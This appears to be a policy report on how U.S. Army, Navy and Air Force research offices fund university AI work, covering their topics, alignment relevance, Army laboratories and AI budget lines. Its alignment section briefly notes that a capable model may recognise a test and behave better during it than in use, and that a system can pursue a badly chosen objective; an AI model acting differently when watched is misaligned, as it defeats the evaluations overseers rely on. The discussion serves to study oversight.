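One rough test of whether a topic reflects a service's needs or a manager's taste is whether another service would have as much reason to pay for the work. The ontology topic fits the Army's needs fairly clearly, since soldiers often have little bandwidth and have to carry their computers. ONR's examples of skilled work include repairing a dock or an aircraft hangar at a remote base and loading mixed cargo. The Navy and Marine Corps do all of these, but Army engineers would also find the same machines useful.

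The description of ONR's generative AI topic doesn't mention ships, sailors or any military use, and the other two offices could have published it unchanged. The topic's chief, Predrag Neskovic, suggests analyzing AI models with network science and testing them somewhat as doctors test brains. This approach seems to reflect personal taste, since another manager with the same worry about unreliable models might have turned to statisticians or software testers. Culver's rejection of standard neural networks also looks like a matter of taste, because no Army mission depends on which kind of learning a machine uses.

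More often, a service's needs explain which problem it funds, and its program managers' tastes explain which method they favor. All three services need robots that can cope when a plan fails. ONR's managers look to neuroscience and psychology, while ARO puts more weight on libraries of separate skills and on specifications for each component. ONR would probably be more receptive to a professor who studies human motor learning, and ARO to one who works on formal logic. These preferences can change quickly when a manager leaves. Hyatt, for example, is the only chief of the ontology topic, which is close to the subject of his ARO program.

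The managers know that their interests overlap, and they run some topics together. Gregory Ruark, whose ARO program includes the effects of humanlike technology on social groups, is one of the three chiefs of AFOSR's ethics topic. An Air Force manager helps lead an ARO topic on materials that manipulate waves, and staff from ARO, DARPA and the Army and Air Force laboratories participate in an ONR topic on augmented reality. The office named beside a topic will manage the award, but other offices may also be interested in the results.

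### How much of this is AI safety research

AI safety research, broadly defined, is work on keeping AI systems from doing harm through errors, attacks or misdirected goals. Alignment is the part that deals with getting systems to pursue the goals people intend. Much of the discussion of alignment is about general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, because they have too many uses for designers to check each one in advance.

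Much of the offices' AI work counts as AI safety in the broad sense. Some of it is about robustness, such as ARO's interest in learning that still works when the input is misleading, and some is about interpretability, including Hyatt's search for the raw data behind a conclusion. ARO's component specifications and provable guarantees would provide assurance. DEVCOM ARL uses the term "AI safety" in its Knowledge Systems topic for work such as rigorous rules for combining components, monitoring while a system runs, and self-repair.

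In nearly all its questions, ARO assumes that somebody already knows what the machine should do, and worries that it will stop doing it when a part fails or an enemy interferes. Alignment researchers also worry that the system learned the wrong goal. A robot could meet every specification ARO hopes for while pursuing a badly chosen objective. ARO comes nearest to this problem when it asks how people turn a vague need into a formal one, because choosing a score that leaves out something important is a classic way to produce a misaligned system.

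ONR's evaluation topic concerns general-purpose models. ONR argues that they are hard to evaluate because there is often no correct answer to compare with theirs, and because the same input can produce different outputs. Human feedback is subjective, and only a handful of companies can afford enough of it. ONR therefore wants a battery of quick tests. It hopes that researchers can detect when a model is likely to invent facts without fully understanding the model, as doctors can detect a brain disorder without fully understanding the brain.

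Researchers could look for patterns inside a model that accompany hallucinations or evasive answers, detect tampering, and combine the judgments of thousands of human evaluators. ONR also asks which evaluations people can safely hand over to other AI systems, and how to train and monitor those systems. ONR warns that if models begin to produce solutions people can't understand, insisting on human judgment could hold them back, but letting them evaluate themselves could create "an AI Frankenstein." Alignment researchers call this problem scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work the supervisor can't fully check.

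So at least one topic is clearly alignment research, though it concerns measuring models rather than training them to have better goals. The medical analogy is also imperfect, because patients rarely try to fool a brain scan, while a capable model may recognize a test and behave better during it than in use. Searching for internal patterns could help, because it relies less on the model's written answers, but it requires access to the model's inner workings. Companies seldom give outsiders that access for their strongest models, and MURI can't pay those companies to take part.

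AFOSR's ethics topic takes a different approach to alignment. AFOSR wants machines that can represent ethical rules, apply different ones in different settings and do so fast enough for a small autonomous platform. It is not interested in the familiar questions of bias, fairness and transparency. It warns against simply copying human ethics, since people judge a robot's behavior differently from a person's. It also doubts that minimizing risk, which requires expressing risk as a number, is the right way to handle ethical questions.

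Earlier attempts were more mechanical. AFOSR cites a 2009 design for an "ethical governor" to restrain lethal action by an autonomous system, and the control barrier function, a mathematical tool that keeps a machine out of states its designers marked as unsafe. Such tools work well when engineers can write the boundary as an equation, such as a minimum distance from a wall, but engineers can hardly write one for whether an attack is proportionate.

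AFOSR accepts that a team may not finish validating its approach within the five years. This is realistic, but it means a project could end without showing whether the machine will follow the rules, which is the first thing a commander would ask. AFOSR wants ethical actions "within the constraints of DoD operations", so a system that reliably met that standard would be aligned with the Pentagon, but people who oppose autonomous weapons altogether would not call it safe.

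Even if ONR chose a team for its evaluation topic, the team would get only about $1.5 million a year for roughly six professors. That funding would also be insecure, because MURI awards depend on the funds available each year and the Navy's usual budget line for them has no 2027 request.

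## ARO's ties to the Army's own AI laboratory and task force

ARO is one of two parts of the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) that pay university researchers. The other, the Army Research Directorate (ARD), does in-house research and funds outside partners who can help with it. Elsewhere in the Army, a task force created in 2018 grew into an AI center that issues its own call for proposals. A professor seeking Army funding for AI could therefore deal with any of the three.

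### How ARO and ARD divide the work

The Army Research Laboratory describes the military applications of ARD's research as often 10 to 20 years away, compared with 20 to 30 years for ARO's. ARD also funds applied research more readily than ARO does, and can fund work up to the prototype stage. ARO makes most of its awards as grants and cooperative agreements, while ARD has historically preferred cooperative agreements, which suit it because its own scientists want to take part in the research.

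ARO and ARD issued separate calls until November 2022, when ARL combined them. Each topic on the shared list is now labeled as ARO or ARD. The label affects what an applicant can ask for, because ARD has no equivalent of ARO's short-term and early-career awards. An idea outside the published topics has to fit one of the laboratory's research competencies.

For example, a professor who studies how robots combine simple skills could propose her idea to ARO or ARD. ARO would mostly care whether the work advanced the science. ARD would also want it to help its own roboticists, who might lend her a vehicle and expect her to test her method on it. With ARD, she could use equipment she could never afford, but she would probably have less freedom to change her research question partway through.

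ARD's awards, unlike ARO's, have to advance the laboratory's own research. This distinction is more accurate than calling ARD "in-house" and ARO "extramural", because some of the people ARD pays work at universities and some ARO staff do research of their own in university laboratories.

The time horizons are also approximate. Nobody can check a 30-year forecast in time for it to be useful, and AI has changed so quickly that a ten-year difference is hard to interpret. The horizons are better evidence of how long each office is willing to wait.

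That patience may become harder to maintain. Kimberly Ploskonka became ARL's acting director on June 15, 2026, and told the staff that their mission "is not simply to conduct research" but to give soldiers an advantage, as the Army Research Laboratory (2026) reported. She is planning a new strategy and wants the laboratory's work to support the Army's current reorganization. A strategy that rewards speed would probably favor ARD's projects over ARO's.

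### ARL's own AI research and its alliances

COA-GPT is one of ARL's most visible in-house AI projects. It is planning software named after "courses of action", the military term for the alternative plans a staff draws up for a commander. ARL tried it in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, during Project Convergence, the Army's main technology experiment. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. This claim covers only speed. The plans could still be bad, and if officers need several hours to check them, most of the time saved is lost.

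The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) also does a good deal of robotics research. Its *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) describes work on ground and air vehicles, the energy systems that power them, and combining generative AI with robots. A separate program studies how people and autonomous machines work as a team.

For larger problems, ARL forms alliances in which its scientists work with universities and companies for years at a time. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has led one of these alliances, on the "Internet of Battlefield Things", since 2017. It studies how to connect large numbers of sensors, vehicles and other devices into networks that still work when an enemy attacks them. ARL committed $25 million to the first five years.

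The Cyber Collaborative Research Alliance studies the science behind protecting Army networks. It received $3.2 million in fiscal 2017, according to the U.S. Army's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018). Forecast International's *U.S. Army Cyber Science Looks to the Edges of Machine Learning* (2025) puts its budget at about $5.5 million a year from 2024 to 2026 and reports that the alliance began turning toward machine learning in 2025. The alliance has no budget request for 2027 under its own name.

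### From model cars to an Army exercise

ARO and ARD belong to the same laboratory partly so that discoveries can pass from universities to Army scientists and then to soldiers. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) documents one case unusually well, although ARO's role in it is unclear.

In 2018 ARL researchers, including the autonomy scientist Ethan Stump, approached Byron Boots at a conference where he was demonstrating machine learning on small radio-controlled cars. They invited him to try his methods on military vehicles. ARL gave Boots and his students data from difficult terrain, ran experiments with them and let them use its sensors and off-road driving software. Commercial software was a poor substitute because it is often designed for roads.

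Boots co-founded Overland AI in 2022. His team entered RACER, a DARPA program on off-road driving, and took first place in its early rounds. Overland AI ran a field experiment with the Army in June 2024 and showed its technology at Project Convergence in 2025. Boots credited ARL with funding the early exploratory research and said DARPA's fast pace helped turn it into a prototype. He rated the prototype at level 5 or 6 on the government's nine-level scale of technical readiness, which means it had worked in realistic conditions but was not a finished product.

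Boots already had a promising method. Through the partnership, ARL supplied rough ground and suitable vehicles, which a typical ARO grant would not have paid for. ARL's press office chose this example, so it isn't evidence of how often such partnerships succeed.

The article credits ARL as a whole and never mentions ARO. Since an in-house scientist helped recruit Boots, ARD seems more likely to have provided the money. It is hard to find an equally well-documented case in which an ARO grant for AI led to something the Army uses. Such cases may exist, because ARO's researchers publish their results, and an engineer can use a theorem from an ARO grant 15 years later without ARO hearing about it. But ARO's claim to be useful to the Army's own AI work rests more on plausibility than on documented cases.

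### From AI Task Force to AI2C

The Army created its AI Task Force on October 2, 2018, under Army Futures Command, which was then in charge of modernization. The task force was based at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and its main job was to help the Army adopt AI. According to a keynote talk by Matty (2020), it was to find the Army's existing machine-learning projects, work out how to expand them, and review policies that stood in their way. It also had to build a test bed, plan how the Army would manage people with AI skills, and support the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

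By August 2021 the task force had become the AI Integration Center (AI2C) and was inviting research proposals, according to DEFTECH's *Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C)* (2021). HSToday describes what appears to be the same call. Much of it was only loosely related to AI, including navigation, sensors for chemical and biological threats, and technology to reduce soldiers' physical burden.

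In October 2025 the Army merged Futures Command, AI2C's parent, with its training command to form the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), as Edwards (2025) reported in *Army Futures Command, TRADOC Merge to Form T2COM*. In February 2026 the Army added a Futures and Concepts Command under T2COM, and ARL now belongs to both. AI2C presumably moved into T2COM too, but its position there and how much independence it has kept are unclear.

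### Whether ARO is the only way in

Like ARO, the Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C) funds academic AI research, although ARL calls itself the Army's "sole fundamental research laboratory". AI2C's *Broad Agency Announcement for Basic, Applied, and Advanced Scientific Research* (2024) runs until May 2029 and accepts proposals from universities, nonprofits and companies, including foreign ones. AI2C can fund them with grants, as ARO does, or with contracts and other agreements. Government laboratories can join a team but not lead one, and AI2C pays them directly.

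AI2C's topics are closer to commercial AI than ARO's. AI2C wants foundation models (large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) and ways to adapt existing ones to new Army uses. It also wants models that learn from very few examples, run on small, rugged computers and help commanders make decisions. A researcher working on large language models would probably find more to apply for at AI2C than at ARO, where one manager rules out mere variations on neural networks.

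Some of AI2C's topics are AI safety research in the broad sense. They include attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, rigorous ways to evaluate a complex system's outputs, and "quantitative approaches to measure ethical compliance", which AFOSR would probably distrust.

A count of W911NF awards would probably miss AI2C's awards, because a contracting office at Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois handles them and uses the prefix W519TC.

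Other parts of the Army work with universities on AI as well:

- **Institute for Creative Technologies:** The Army has sponsored this University of Southern California institute since 1999. Its Army program manager, writing in the U.S. Army's *Preparing for the Cyber Battlespace*, describes urging its laboratories to work almost exclusively on AI.
- **Automotive Research Center:** The University of Michigan leads this center, where academics, Army scientists and industry engineers model ground vehicles. DVIDS's *ARC review demonstrates how digital engineering, collaboration deliver tech at speed* lists autonomy among its subjects.
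- **TDAC:** This Army analysis organization has its own open call, and TDAC includes a topic on how to analyze systems that use AI.

ARO is still the most natural choice for a professor who wants a grant to pursue her own basic research question. Most of the alternatives expect her to work on something closer to an Army product or to join an existing center.

### The AI budget lines with no request for 2027

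In fiscal 2022 the Army began funding AI and machine learning through budget lines of their own. The Department of War gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| AI and machine-learning line | 2025 actual | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 9.9 | 17.0 | none |
| Applied research | 17.1 | 13.7 | none |
| Advanced technology development | 25.0 | 37.5 | none |
| **Total** | **52.0** | **68.2** | **none** |

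ARO did not control this money. HigherGov, a company that summarizes federal budget documents, links all three budget lines to AI2C. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research* describes a research hub at Carnegie Mellon, guided by AI2C, that brings together academics, companies and the government. AI2C managed the applied line, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*. The applied projects included predicting when vehicles and aircraft would need maintenance, matching soldiers to jobs, and getting teams of air and ground sensors to find targets together. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies*, which covers the 2024 request, reports that Army Futures Command carried out the advanced work and AI2C coordinated it.

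Some of the research classed as basic had a practical purpose. One project at the hub, intended to support long-range weapons, dealt with a problem at test ranges, where the Army uses stand-ins for real targets. An AI system trained on the real objects has to recognize the stand-ins too. This work is hard to describe as seeking knowledge without a product in mind. The Army's budget categories therefore don't separate ARO's work from AI2C's very well, even when both use basic research money.

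The money might have moved to other budget lines, as has happened before. In 2018 the cyber alliance was one project within the Army's line for university and industry research centers. It later got its own line, and anyone checking only the old project code might have thought the alliance had ended. The Army could easily split up the AI projects in the same way, moving maintenance, personnel and intelligence work to lines for those subjects.

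The Army also appears to want to do less of this work itself. In *Reviewing Department of War Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs*, Manning (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that a review of Army research he began in April 2025 had identified autonomy, along with command, control and communications, as areas where the Army should use commercial technology. He said the 2027 request shows the review's full effect. Several of AI2C's projects closely fit the areas the review identified.

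Many of the budget lines that might have absorbed the AI projects are also shrinking. The 2027 request cuts applied research on combat vehicles by 58% and on communications networks by half. Counter-drone and electronic warfare research would grow, but those lines are unlikely to fund software that matches soldiers to jobs. Judging from the pattern of cuts, the Army probably means to end some of the AI projects or leave them to industry, and to continue others under different names. Manning did not mention AI2C or its budget lines.

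It would also be a change of plan, since in early 2023 the Army expected to spend $14.7 million on the advanced line in 2027. Congress could restore money for 2027, as it provided $17.0 million for the basic line in 2026 after the Army asked for $7.0 million. If it doesn't, and AI2C finds no other source, the center's call could remain open until 2029 with very little funding.
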